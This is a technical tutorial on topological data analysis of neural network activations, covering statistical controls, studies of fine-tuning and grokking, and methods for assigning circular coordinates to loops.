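The way labels are shuffled should match the design of the experiment. If every clean prompt has a poisoned partner, the labels should be swapped only within pairs. The number of tests also matters. Testing 41 statistics at five layers takes 205 tests, and about ten would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if there were no real differences.

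### Confidence bands

A confidence band gives a minimum length for significant bars without simulating a null dataset. Fasy, Lecci and colleagues derived this band from the stability theorem in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (2013). They assume that the points come from an unknown smooth shape, and estimate a distance c such that, with 95% confidence, every part of the shape lies within c of a sample point. As with landmark points, sampling can then create or destroy only bars of length 4c or less. These bars lie in a band along the diagonal of the persistence diagram, and points outside the band count as significant.

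You can estimate c by drawing many subsamples and measuring how far the omitted points lie from the nearest retained point. For a well-sampled ring of radius 1, c might be 0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.4. The bar for the ring's loop is about 1.7 long, well above that threshold.

The band is usually far too wide for activations. In the small cloud of clean prompts that Fay and colleagues compared with competition attacks, the median H0 death was 56. Most H0 deaths are distances to a nearest neighbour, so c would be at least about 56 and the threshold at least 224, whereas the loops typically lasted about 2. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) warns that confidence sets derived from stability are often conservative. The assumption that points lie on a smooth, low-dimensional shape is also doubtful when activations vary in hundreds of directions.

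*On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2013) instead uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement. The resulting bands can be narrower, but the method's guarantee for barcodes applies to the topology of an estimated density, and density estimation is impractical in thousands of dimensions. Resampling the points and recomputing the Vietoris–Rips barcode isn't equivalent. A bootstrap sample of 250 points contains only about 158 distinct points, so its H0 deaths and H1 births tend to be too late.

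### A proposed universal distribution for noise

Bobrowski and Skraba suggest that the noise in every barcode follows the same distribution. In *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022), they measure each loop by π, its death divided by its birth, which doesn't depend on the size of the cloud. *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) applies the test to brain and financial networks, and reports that the ratio also works well with outliers, because a loop through an outlier forms late and so has a small ratio.

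For Vietoris–Rips barcodes, the test transforms each ratio to

x = ln ln π − M − 0.577,

where M is the average of ln ln π over all the loops. (For complexes built from balls, the terms ln ln π and M are halved.) The conjecture is that for noise x has the density e^(x − e^x), called the left-skewed Gumbel distribution, whatever space or distribution the points come from. The p-value of a loop is then exp(−e^x), which simplifies to

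p = exp(−0.56 R),

where R is the loop's value of ln π divided by the geometric mean of ln π over all loops.

Suppose a barcode has 238 loops and this geometric mean is 0.03, so a typical loop dies at a scale about 3% above its birth. To allow for 238 tests at the 5% level, p must be below 0.05/238, or 0.00021. R must then exceed 15, so a loop must die at a scale at least 1.57 times its birth scale. A loop born at scale 60 would pass if it died at 95 but not if it died at 80. Squaring every distance doubles ln π for every loop and leaves R unchanged, so the result is the same whether the software reports distances or squared distances.

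If the conjecture holds for the cloud, a loop that passes the test is unlikely to come from random sampling. The conjecture concerns large samples of independent points, and a few hundred activations may be too few. The kind of randomness also matters. *Probing universal dynamics with topological data analysis in a gluonic plasma* (2023) applied the transformation to simulated fields on a regular grid, found some departures from the Gumbel curve, and attributes them to the grid. The test also relies on most of the loops being noise, since the average M comes from the same barcode.

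### Tracking four models through fine-tuning

Few studies of language models have tested their barcodes as thoroughly as *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama 1.1B, Gemma 3 1B, Phi-3-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B on responses that people had preferred in a public dataset. They trained three versions of each model, with objectives they called helpful, harmless and mixed. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

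At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), they ran the same 250 prompts per condition, drew 64 subsamples of 160 activations at each layer and computed barcodes. They reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. The paper says these are the same ones Fay and colleagues used, but it lists 19 statistics for H0, while Fay and colleagues list 10. Most of the results concern one late layer and prompts that request something harmful.

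The team measured how fast the H1 barcodes changed by computing the Wasserstein distance between barcodes from consecutive checkpoints, taken every five training steps up to about step 50. The distance rose to a peak near step 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral, then fell.

They tested this against shuffled checkpoints. The share of total movement that fell in the first third of the window was significantly larger than in the shuffled versions for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective. The exception was Gemma with the helpful objective (p = 0.12). The early peak also recurred when they retrained three models with new random seeds, which changed the initial values of the trained additions and the order of the data.

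The peak is therefore real, but shuffling the order tests only its timing. Any run that changes quickly and then settles would pass the test, whether the change was in shape or size.

The paper's second null model, a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, gave about 238 H1 bars and an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07. This entropy equals ln 159, the maximum for a cloud of 160 points, so the Gaussian cloud was apparently the size of one subsample. A count of 238 loops in 160 activations would therefore not be evidence of structure. The fine-tuned models had H0 entropies close to the Gaussian value, so their H0 bars were nearly equal in length, as in high-dimensional noise.

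Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in how all 41 statistics change together. For a stronger test, one could sample a Gaussian cloud with the real covariance at every checkpoint and measure its speed of change in the same way. If its curve matched the real one, changes in covariance would be enough to explain the peak.

### Why 64 subsamples are not 64 observations

Subsamples of 160 points from the same 250 overlap heavily, so treating them as independent makes the results look far more certain than they are. This error is called pseudoreplication.

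A simple average shows how large the error can be. Suppose a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. Its mean over 250 independently chosen prompts has a standard error of 1/√250, or 0.063. The means of subsamples of 160 have a standard deviation of only 0.047 around the cloud's mean. An analyst who treats 64 of these means as independent divides 0.047 by √64 and gets a standard error of 0.006, almost eleven times too small. A test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 85% of the time when two clouds come from the same population of prompts. Drawing more subsamples makes the problem worse, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the number of prompts stays at 250.

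Barcode statistics have the same problem as simple averages. When Malhotra and colleagues deliberately ran the test on subsamples, the p-values for differences between objectives fell far below 0.05. They therefore averaged the 64 summaries into one and based their main conclusions on effect sizes, using p-values mainly for the control tests.

The same caution applies to the perfect classification that Fay and colleagues reported, where the training and test summaries shared many activations. For each condition, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations, or 262,144 draws, from a collection of about 62,000 examples, so each activation appeared in at least four subsamples on average. Splitting the prompts into training and test sets before subsampling would prevent this overlap.

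The right unit of observation depends on the claim. It is the prompt for a claim about a kind of prompt, and the training run for a claim about a fine-tuning objective. Running 10,000 prompts through one fine-tuned model still gives only one observation of the objective.

### Do the objectives leave different barcodes?

With one run per objective, the team couldn't test whether the objectives differed, because their statistic adds up the squared differences between every pair of objectives and doesn't change when the labels of the three runs are swapped. Using three seeds per objective gave each model nine runs, so the team could compare the real grouping with other ways of dividing the runs into threes.

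| Model | p-value for a difference between objectives in the early window |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.998 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 |

The objectives were therefore indistinguishable during the early burst. The paper gives the test's smallest possible p-value as about 0.0006, based on 1,680 label assignments. But renaming the groups doesn't affect the statistic, so there are only 280 different groupings and the true minimum is about 0.004, which doesn't change the result.

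All three p-values are oddly close to 1, which means that the objectives were more alike than random groupings of the same runs. One likely reason is that the three objectives shared seeds, as they did in the main experiments. If the seed affects the barcode more than the objective does, each real group contains one run from every seed and the group averages nearly coincide, while random groupings mix the seeds unevenly. Shuffling the objectives only within each seed would remove this effect. This test would allow 36 groupings and a minimum p-value of 0.028, so it might still detect a difference that the published test did not.

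The paper claims that objectives leave distinguishable signatures at the end of training, where some effect sizes reached one to two standard deviations. The team did not repeat that part with new seeds, so the difference between two objectives could be a difference between two runs. The paper also reports that H0 entropy fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3, the only model already trained to follow instructions. It attributes this to the starting point, but with only one such model, the cause could be something else about Phi-3.

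### Did simpler measurements find the same thing?

The team also tracked three ordinary measures of the same clouds: the movement of the mean activation, the total variance and the average distance between points. All three showed the early burst, so detecting it doesn't require persistent homology. In Gemma, the movement of the mean and the change in variance returned to baseline by about step 35, while the Wasserstein distance between barcodes stayed higher. The team interprets this as evidence of continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures don't detect.

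Small independent movements could produce the same pattern. If each of 250 activations moves by 1 in a random direction, their mean moves by only about 0.06, because the movements mostly cancel. The Wasserstein distance adds up the changes in hundreds of bars, which don't cancel. It would stay above zero as long as training kept moving the points, even without any lasting change in shape. The missing baseline is the average distance that individual activations move between checkpoints. Adding random movements of that size to a fixed cloud would show how much Wasserstein distance they produce.

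The spacing of the checkpoints also limits the comparison with behaviour. In five of nine runs, the barcode's speed of change peaked one checkpoint before that of the model's output probabilities, and in the other four they peaked at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints were only five training steps apart, so the paper can show little more than that the two peaks came close together.

### Counting loops in representations of time

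In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) examined how seven language models represent time horizons. Some of their prompts state the horizon directly, with phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". Others imply it through an activity, such as paying a seasonal bill or planning an estate. At each layer, Gupta and Shenk compared the barcodes of the short-horizon and long-horizon clouds.

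They ran good controls for their linear classifiers, which separated short from long horizons with about 99% accuracy at their best layers. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. They report no corresponding null for the barcodes, which affects what each topological result can show.

The bottleneck distance between the short and long H0 barcodes was 1.6 to 5.3 times larger for implied horizons than for stated ones. The distance between the barcodes of two finite samples is almost always positive, and it tends to be larger when the samples are more varied. The implied prompts name many different activities, while the stated ones draw on 13 time phrases. Shuffling the "short" and "long" labels within each pair of prompts would show how large a distance to expect in each dataset if the horizon had no effect.

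The difference in loop count between the two clouds fluctuated around zero, with no trend across layers. Gupta and Shenk take this to mean that the horizons don't differ in their number of topological features. That is a fair description, but two structureless clouds of equal size would give the same result. Without a matched Gaussian cloud, we can't tell from the counts whether either cloud has more loops than noise would produce.

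They also found that the Wasserstein distance was much larger than the bottleneck distance, and interpreted this as a sign of a smooth transition between short and long horizons. But any two barcodes with many slightly different bars would show the same gap, including barcodes computed from two random halves of the short-horizon prompts.

The scale of the activations is also uncertain. The main text gives the barcode distances in raw activation units, but the appendix says that the activations were first rescaled to unit length. The appendix also reports that total persistence, divided by the average length of the original activations, falls almost to zero by the output. That average length grows 5-fold to 192-fold with depth, so if the activations already had unit length, the division alone could produce most of the fall.

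Gupta and Shenk conclude that the horizon lies in a low-dimensional, roughly linear subspace and not in loops. The classifiers support this conclusion much better than the barcodes do. They also infer loops because the path through ten average activations, from one day to 500 years, is never straight, but a curved path need not contain a loop, since it could be an open arc.

### A minimum set of controls

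A comparison of barcodes should include at least the following:

1. State the unit of observation and how many there are. Split the data by that unit before subsampling, and average the subsamples from each cloud before testing.
2. Use equal numbers of points, and repeat the comparison after dividing births and deaths by each cloud's median distance.
3. Measure the distance between random halves of the same condition, and compare it with the distance between conditions computed from samples of the same size.
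4. Shuffle the labels within matched pairs, seeds or other blocks. For a claim about timing, shuffle the order of the checkpoints as well.
5. Run the full procedure on Gaussian clouds with the real mean and covariance, fitted separately at each layer or checkpoint.
6. Report the same comparison for the mean activation, the total variance, the median distance and, if the same prompts appear in both clouds, the average movement of individual activations.
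7. For a claim about one loop, compare its length or ratio with the largest value in each null cloud, so that the test allows for the number of loops.
8. For a claim about training, repeat the training with at least three seeds, including the part of the run on which the claim depends.
9. For a claim that the same loop persists across layers, use zigzag persistence or compare the prompts along the loop. Similar bars are not enough.

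## Checking the method where the right answer is known

An analyst who finds a loop in a language model's activations usually has no independent record of the true shape to check it against. Researchers can check the method in a few settings where the shape is known, such as data built with a chosen number of holes, photographs of an object taken through a full turn, or a network trained on arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

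### Data built with known holes

For *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim built three datasets, each with two classes that no straight cut can separate.

| Dataset | Class A | Betti numbers of A | Class B | Betti numbers of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | nine discs | 9, 0 | a large disc with nine holes, which the small discs fill | 1, 9 |
| D-II | nine solid rings | 9, 9, 0 | nine more rings, each linked with one in class A | 9, 9, 0 |
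| D-III | nine hollow spheres | 9, 0, 9 | nine larger spheres outside them and nine balls inside | 18, 0, 9 |

They trained small networks, typically with ten layers and 15 neurons in each hidden layer, until the networks classified every training point correctly. They trained at least 30 networks of each design and estimated the Betti numbers at every layer.

They joined each point to its 14 nearest neighbours (35 in the two three-dimensional datasets), measured distance as the number of steps through this graph, and built the complex at a single scale of 2.5 steps rather than computing a full barcode each time. They chose settings that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input data and kept them for all later layers.

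The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer, usually until each class had one component and no holes. They fell faster in networks that used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, than in networks that used tanh, which squeezes every number between −1 and 1. Naitzat and colleagues concluded that networks classify by simplifying topology.

For the tanh networks, however, the right answer at the hidden layers is also known mathematically, and the measurements differ from it. Tanh maps different numbers to different values, and almost every 15-by-15 weight matrix maps different points to different points, so the hidden layers can bend and stretch the discs but cannot merge them. Naitzat and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the drop to rounding, since a computer stores tanh of any large number as exactly 1. Another possible explanation is that a layer squeezes two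 discs so close together that a point's 14 nearest neighbours include points from the other disc. The graph then joins the discs even though a gap remains.

They also tested real data, where the correct answer is unknown and the choice of scale matters more. For images of the handwritten digit zero, they added up the first three Betti numbers at each layer.

| Scale (steps) | Input | Output, ReLU | Output, tanh |
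|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 1 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the smallest scale, both networks greatly simplify the data. At the largest scale, the input is already as simple as possible, and the tanh network makes it slightly more complicated. At the middle scale, the tanh network's total falls from 6 to 1 by layer 3, rises to 14 at layer 5 and ends at 4.

Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, later tested the original conclusion without using distances between activations. A ReLU network divides its input space into many flat-sided regions and applies a single linear map plus a shift within each one. Such a network can change the topology of the data only by sending different points to the same place. Beshkov used linear programming to search for such points, glued the matching ones together in the input data, and computed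 the homology of the result.

Repeating the original analysis on 7,500 to 8,000 points per dataset reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers. The gluing method gave a much slower fall in all three datasets. Beshkov concludes that the earlier measurements probably described geometry, with classes twisted or squeezed until they only looked simpler. But the gluing method searches only regions that contain data points, so it can miss coincidences and make the fall look too slow. It can also wrongly count a coincidence with a location where no real data would lie.

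One of Beshkov's smaller tests shows the same problem in a single barcode. A network learned to map 500 points on a line segment to a curve in the plane whose ends came close together without touching. The Euclidean barcode had a long H1 bar even though the curve has no loops, as with the open horseshoe in the discussion of H1.

### A twisted surface

Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, used a surface in four dimensions, described as a torus with a twist like that of a Klein bottle. Two angles, θ and φ, give the position of each point:

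x = (R + r cos θ) cos φ, y = (R + r cos θ) sin φ,

z = r sin θ cos(φ/2), w = r sin θ sin(φ/2).

The barcode of the raw points had two long H1 bars, and Shahidullah took two loops to be the likely answer. That is correct only in arithmetic modulo 2, which Ripser uses by default. Increasing φ by a full turn has the same effect as replacing θ with −θ, so the surface is a Klein bottle. On a Klein bottle, the loop round the tube, followed twice, bounds a piece of the surface. Modulo 2, going round twice cancels to zero, so the loop still counts. Modulo 3, it does not cancel, so the loop no longer counts and only one remains. If a surface might be twisted, the barcode is worth computing with both moduli.

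The network had hidden layers of 10, 30 and 10 neurons and learned to distinguish points on the surface from random noise with about 98% accuracy. Shahidullah grouped each layer's activations with a clustering algorithm and computed barcodes for the clusters. In the first two layers, the barcodes still had loops like the original ones, but with much shorter bars. In the third layer of the ReLU network, the clusters were too noisy to give a barcode. Similar loops seemed to last longer in a tanh network.

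Shahidullah says these results are inconclusive, and the experiment's design leaves two explanations open. The network may have destroyed the loops, which a classifier doesn't need to preserve, or the clustering may have mixed noise points with surface points. The experimenter knew which points came from the surface, so computing the barcode from those points alone would have ruled out the second explanation. Checking whether a deeper layer's barcode is correct requires knowing both the shape of the input and what the network did to it, as with the tanh networks above.

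### Objects photographed through a full turn

Photographing objects on a turntable gives real images with a known arrangement. The COIL-100 collection contains 100 objects, each photographed at 72 angles five degrees apart, so the photographs of one object should form a closed curve. In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) used this collection to compare two ways of training a vision transformer without labels. They varied the colour and sharpness of the images during training.

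For each of the 100 objects, they divided all distances by their median, computed the barcode of the object's 72 points, and took the longest H1 bar. They then reported the median length of these bars.

| Points | Median length of the longest H1 bar |
|---|---|
| 72 points evenly spaced on a circle | 1.16 |
| Photographs, as raw pixels | 0.387 |
| Encoder trained with the new method | 0.190 |
| Encoder trained with the older method | 0.175 |

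The first row follows from the formulas for evenly spaced rings. On a circle of radius 1, the bar runs from 0.09 to 1.73 and the median distance is 1.41. The encoder rows are averages over three training runs at the end of training. The median for each method stayed at or below 0.196 at every checkpoint.

The loop is therefore present in the pixels, but its bar is about a third of the ideal length, and the encoders halve that. Tandon and colleagues emphasise that their method preserves the loop better than the older one, but the difference of 0.015 is small compared with the loss from pixels to encoder. At the checkpoints with the best classification accuracy, the new method did better in only two of three runs.

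An encoder with a short H1 bar may still preserve the angle, because a curve can pass through the photographs in the right order but bend through so many directions that its bar is short. In a separate test with two figurines turning independently, the group predicted both angles from the activations of other encoders trained with the two methods, and the average error was about three degrees.

The correct answer also varies between objects. A plain bowl looks the same from every side, so its 72 photographs would nearly coincide and any loop would come from small differences in lighting or position. The reported medians combine all 100 objects and aren't compared with random points, so they don't show how many objects have a loop that random points would be unlikely to produce.

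### Modular addition and grokking

The strongest test so far uses networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach a fixed modulus p. With a modulus of 197, for example, 17 + 180 = 0. There are only p² possible sums, so researchers can train on some of them and test on all the others.

Small networks often learn this task in two stages. They soon memorise the training answers, so they get every training question right but still fail on new ones. Thousands of steps later, test accuracy rises sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

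A network can solve the task by placing each number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then becomes adding their angles. A single circle distinguishes the answers poorly. If the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one, then for p = 197 the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.9995. Adding circles with other frequencies helps, because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

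Each number then has a position in several planes at once. As a runs from 0 to p and so returns to its starting point, it traces a closed curve that winds k₁ times round the circle in the first plane, k₂ times in the second, and so on. If the circles have radii r₁, r₂ and so on, the distance D between two numbers that differ by d is given by

D² = 4r₁² sin²(πk₁d/p) + 4r₂² sin²(πk₂d/p) + …

Seven numbers are enough to show what this does to a barcode.

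| Arrangement of seven numbers | H1 bars |
|---|---|
| One circle of radius 1 (k = 1) | 0.87 to 1.95 |
| The same, plus a circle of radius 0.5 (k = 2) | 1.17 to 2.00 |
| The same, plus a circle of radius 1 (k = 2) | 1.79 to 2.13 and 2.13 to 2.50 |

The weaker second frequency delays the birth and reduces the bar's length from 1.08 to 0.83. When both frequencies are equally strong, there are two short bars and no dominant loop. At 2.13 the triangles form a twisted band whose edge is the first loop, so the choice of arithmetic matters again. Modulo 3, the two bars become a single bar from 1.79 to 2.50.

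With many more numbers, the points spread over a torus that has one loop for each frequency. If the sampling is dense, each loop dies at about 1.73 times the radius of its circle, so the strongest frequency gives a dominant bar and the weaker ones give secondary bars. But the sampling thins out quickly as the number of frequencies grows. With 197 numbers, two frequencies leave about 14 positions per circle (the square root of 197), and five leave only about three (the fifth root), too few to outline a loop. A network could therefore solve the task perfectly with five equal circles and have no long H1 bar.

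### What happened to the barcodes

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain networks without attention) on addition modulo p, for p = 113, 149 and 197. They trained each network on 20, 25 or 30% of the sums for 60,000 steps and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Their main point cloud was the embedding matrix, which has one vector of 128 numbers for each of the p inputs. They centred and normalised each cloud before computing its barcode.

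| Cloud, for modulus 197 | Longest H1 bar before grokking | Longest H1 bar after grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embeddings | 0.075–0.08 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Multilayer perceptron, embeddings | about 0.08 | 0.29–0.35 |

The rise coincided with the rise in test accuracy, between steps 15,000 and 20,000 for transformers trained on 30% of the sums and between 35,000 and 45,000 for those trained on 20%. In the third hidden layer of the perceptron, the longest bar reached 0.4 to 0.5. The pattern was the same for the other two moduli. The H0 bars became shorter as test accuracy improved, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between accuracy and total H0 persistence in the transformer's embeddings. Neighbouring numbers had moved closer together relative to the size of the cloud, as expected if a scattered cloud settles onto a curve.

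These values are well below those of a single perfect ring. For 197 evenly spaced numbers, the ring's bar would be about 1.7 long if the ring had radius 1, or 0.85 if the largest distance were 1. The shorter bars are consistent with a solution that uses several frequencies, though leftover noise in the embeddings would also shorten them.

The total length of all H1 bars is less trustworthy than the longest bar. Tang and colleagues report that the total rose in the transformer from about 20 to between 30 and 50. If no bar is longer than 0.08, a total of 20 requires at least 250 loops among 197 points, even if every bar is that long. A random cloud of this size can have about 250 loops, but their bar lengths would vary widely, so the total would be less than 20. The two statistics may therefore be on different scales.

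The total also moves in different directions in different experiments. In the third hidden layer of the perceptron trained with modulus 149, it fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10 while the longest bar grew. Sun and colleagues measured total H1 persistence, without normalising, for 300 test inputs in two-layer transformers that learned modular addition or multiplication. The total fell during grokking in ten of twelve runs and rose slightly in the other two. When activations settle onto a simple shape, many short loops disappear while one long loop forms, so the longest bar can grow while the total rises or falls, depending on which change is larger.

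### Controls for the grokking result

To check that the loop doesn't appear just from enough training, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. Transformers with up to 10% of their labels shuffled still grokked, and their longest H1 bar still grew. With 20% or more shuffled, they memorised the training data but never generalised, and the correlation between the length of the longest bar and test accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.08 in the embeddings. This drop alone is weak evidence, because test accuracy that hardly changes can't correlate strongly with anything. The training curves are more convincing because they show the barcode changing less as more labels are shuffled.

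The timing suggests that the barcode is little use as an early warning. In transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the barcode did, a gap of two saved checkpoints. In perceptrons, accuracy and the barcode changed together.

Another test used networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have no obvious cyclic order. The longest H1 bar grew slowly, the total rose and then fell, and no loop became dominant. So the method doesn't always find a ring when a network learns to generalise. But nobody knows the true topology of handwritten digits, so this result can't be checked against a known answer the way the modular addition result can.

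Grokking also concentrates the embeddings in a few directions, and some of the increase from 0.08 to 0.25 could come from this concentration alone. The covariance-matched Gaussian cloud described earlier, fitted at each checkpoint, would show how much.

### Fourier analysis and local dimension on the same models

Modular addition has a known period, so researchers can look for the circles directly. Tang and colleagues repeated a Fourier analysis that they credit to Nanda and colleagues on one transformer with modulus 197. The analysis measures how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency as the input runs from 0 to 196. Early in training, the strength was spread over many frequencies, and later a few dominated. The group also measured the network's accuracy using only the dominant frequencies, and again with those frequencies removed. Both accuracies changed at the time of grokking.

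They also estimated the local dimension of the second layer's activations from nearest-neighbour distances. It rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and dropped to about 5 at grokking. The drop shows that the activations became simpler, but not whether they contain loops, because a filled five-dimensional ball and a curved five-dimensional surface full of loops would give the same estimate. The estimate is also only indirectly comparable with the H1 results in the table, which come from the embeddings.

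| Method | What the analyst must know beforehand | What it reveals about modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier analysis | which vector belongs to which number, and the period | the frequencies, their strengths, and whether the answers depend on them |
| Local dimension | nothing | a drop in complexity |
| H1 barcode | nothing | a loop, and the range of scales over which it lasts |

When the period is known, the barcode adds little to the Fourier analysis, which identifies each circle and can be used to test whether the network uses it. The experiment is more useful as a check on the barcode, because the barcode showed a change in shape when the circular solution appeared, even though its computation used neither the order of the numbers nor the fact that the task is cyclic.

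This independence from order could help with multiplication. For the modulus 97, the natural cycle through the non-zero numbers multiplies by 5 each time, giving 1, 5, 25, 28, 43 and so on. A Fourier analysis in ordinary counting order (1, 2, 3 and so on) could miss a circle arranged this way, while a barcode would be the same whatever the order of the labels. Comparing barcodes from addition and multiplication would test this advantage directly.

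### A second study with a random-cloud comparison

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained much deeper transformers, with 48 layers, on arithmetic modulo 97. They tracked the longest H1 bar of the embeddings through training and compared it with bars from a random point cloud. The bar was negligible before grokking, then sharply grew much longer than the random cloud's bars and stayed that way. They call this "mathematical proof" of a loop, but a long bar is only strong evidence against the particular kind of randomness used in the comparison. Because the random cloud doesn't share the embeddings' covariance, this comparison also leaves the effect of concentration untested.

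Zhang and colleagues then assigned each number an angle from its position on the ring and compared these angles with the numbers themselves. After grokking, the circular correlation approached 1, so the numbers lay around the ring in the expected order. They also checked whether combining the positions of two numbers gave the position of their sum, and the error fell to nearly zero. These checks do more than the barcode to establish what the loop is, because they would fail if the numbers were in random order around the ring, while the barcode would still show a loop. The embeddings' Fourier strength also became concentrated at the same stage of training, and shuffling the entries of the embedding matrix destroyed this concentration.

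### Applying the lessons to an unknown shape

Modular addition is an easy case for the barcode because the embedding of a number represents little besides that number, so the circles can account for most of the variation in the point cloud. In a language model, an activation that places a weekday on a ring also reflects the rest of the sentence.

The earlier noise formula gives a rough estimate of how large a ring must be to stand out in the barcode. Suppose a densely sampled ring of radius r lies in a cloud whose other variation has total variance V, spread over many directions. The ring's bar then runs from about √(2V) to √(3r² + 2V). For the death to be at least 1.25 times the birth, r must be at least 0.61√V. A ring of that radius accounts for about 27% of the cloud's total variance. A ring that accounts for much less than a quarter of the variance is therefore unlikely to stand out in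 a Euclidean barcode of individual activations, and most variables in a language model's activations probably fall below that level.

Analysts can measure this limit on their own data by planting a loop with a known size:

1. Choose two perpendicular directions in activation space at random and give every activation a random angle α.
2. Add r cos α along the first direction and r sin α along the second.
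3. Run the complete analysis, including any rescaling, projection and null model.
4. Repeat with larger values of r until the analysis reliably finds the planted loop.

If the method first detects the planted ring at r = 60, finding no loop in the original data is evidence only against rings of about that radius or larger. The planted ring is round and flat, so repeating the test with a curve that winds through several planes would give a more cautious limit.

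When a point cloud's true shape is unknown, a long bar may not mean there is a loop. Beshkov's open curve has no loop but still produced a long bar. The analyst should therefore first try to fill the widest gap in the cloud with new prompts, as with the horseshoe.

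## Finding out what a loop stands for and whether the model uses it

A long H1 bar that passes every test against noise and scale establishes only that the point cloud has a hole. To make a claim about the model, the analyst has to find out which prompts surround the hole, what property varies around it, and whether the model's output depends on that property. The circle of weekdays in language models is the most thoroughly studied example, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

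### Locating the loop

The quickest way to locate a loop is to read the prompts along a representative cycle, the sum of edges that many programs can return for a bar. If these prompts contain Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and so on in order, a first guess is that the loop stands for the days of the week.

A bar can have many representatives, however. Any other route round the hole is equally valid if triangles fill the area between the two. In the earlier example, seven tight weekday clusters of 100 prompts each are spaced evenly round a circle. A route needs only one prompt from each cluster, so there are 100⁷, or 100 trillion, shortest representatives. The program's choice depends on the order in which it processes the edges, and it may return a longer route. The particular Wednesday prompt on the list is therefore not meaningful. The representative also gives no position for the other 693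 prompts.

### An angle for every point

A circular coordinate assigns an angle to every point in the cloud, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary route around the loop. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson introduced the method, and Paik and Park (2023) describe it briefly in *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis*. The steps are easiest to follow on the unit square with corners A, B, C and D.

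1. Pick a scale between the loop's birth and death, and build the complex there. At scale 1.2 the square has its four sides and no triangles.
2. Find a cocycle for the loop. A cocycle puts a number on every edge, with a direction, so that the numbers add up to zero round every triangle. To detect the loop, they must not add up to zero round the hole. For the square, put 1 on the edge from D to A and 0 on the other three sides.
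3. Convert the cocycle to ordinary whole numbers. Programs compute it modulo a prime, so with a modulus of 47, for example, a value of 46 becomes −1. If some triangles no longer add up to zero, the cocycle needs a correction, which in rare cases doesn't exist.
4. Smooth the values. Give every point a number f, and add f(end) − f(start) to each edge. The total round the hole stays at 1, because each point's f enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Choose the f that makes the sum of the squared edge values as small as possible. In the square, every side ends up with 0.25.
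5. Give one point the angle 0, and add the edge values along any path to each of the others. A, B, C and D get 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of a turn, or 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Two paths to the same point can differ only by whole turns.

The modulus has to be odd, because 1 and −1 are equal modulo 2, so the direction of each edge is lost. Ripser's default of 2 is therefore unsuitable here.

Paik and Park show that uneven sampling distorts the angles. Dense regions have more edges and so dominate the sum of squares, which makes the coordinate change slowly there and quickly where points are sparse. In the weekday example, suppose there are 100 prompts for each day from Monday to Saturday but only ten for Sunday. At a scale just large enough to join neighbouring clusters, 10,000 edges link Monday to Tuesday but only 1,000 link Sunday to Monday. Minimising the sum of squares then puts Sunday 144°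 from each of its neighbours and the other adjacent days 14.4° apart, although the clusters are evenly spaced.

One of their remedies is to weight the edges using an estimate of local density. Another is to minimise a higher power of the edge values, which penalises large jumps more heavily. With fourth powers, the gaps in the example become 83° and 39°, closer to the correct 51.4°. Using the same number of prompts for each day avoids the problem altogether.

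### Matching the angle to a variable

To interpret an angle, the analyst has to compare it with something known about the prompts. Colouring a plot by one variable after another is slow and subjective, and with enough variables, one will seem to fit. CIRCOL, the method Grande and Meilă present in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, makes the comparison systematic by computing two numbers for each candidate angle the analyst supplies.

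The first number is a coefficient, which for a smoothly varying candidate is the number of times it goes round as the data go once round the loop. To find it, CIRCOL takes the short angular difference along every edge and projects these differences onto the smoothed cocycle. The second number is the candidate's energy, a weighted sum of the squares of these differences, with weights that correct for uneven density. Among candidates that account for the loop, CIRCOL selects the one with the lowest energy. If there are several loops, it selects the set with the lowest total energy that accounts for all of them.

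Here is how five candidates would fare on seven evenly spaced weekdays, if only neighbouring days are joined:

| Candidate angle | Coefficient | Energy relative to calendar order |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar order | 1 | 1 |
| Calendar order with Monday and Tuesday swapped | 1 | 1.86 |
| Twice round per week | 2 | 4 |
| Three times round per week | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday and Sunday a quarter turn from the other days | 0 | 0.88 |

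The last candidate has the lowest energy but doesn't go round the loop, so it doesn't explain the loop. The swapped order has the right coefficient, and its higher energy is the only evidence against it. A fractional coefficient suggests that the candidate's values jump between neighbouring points.

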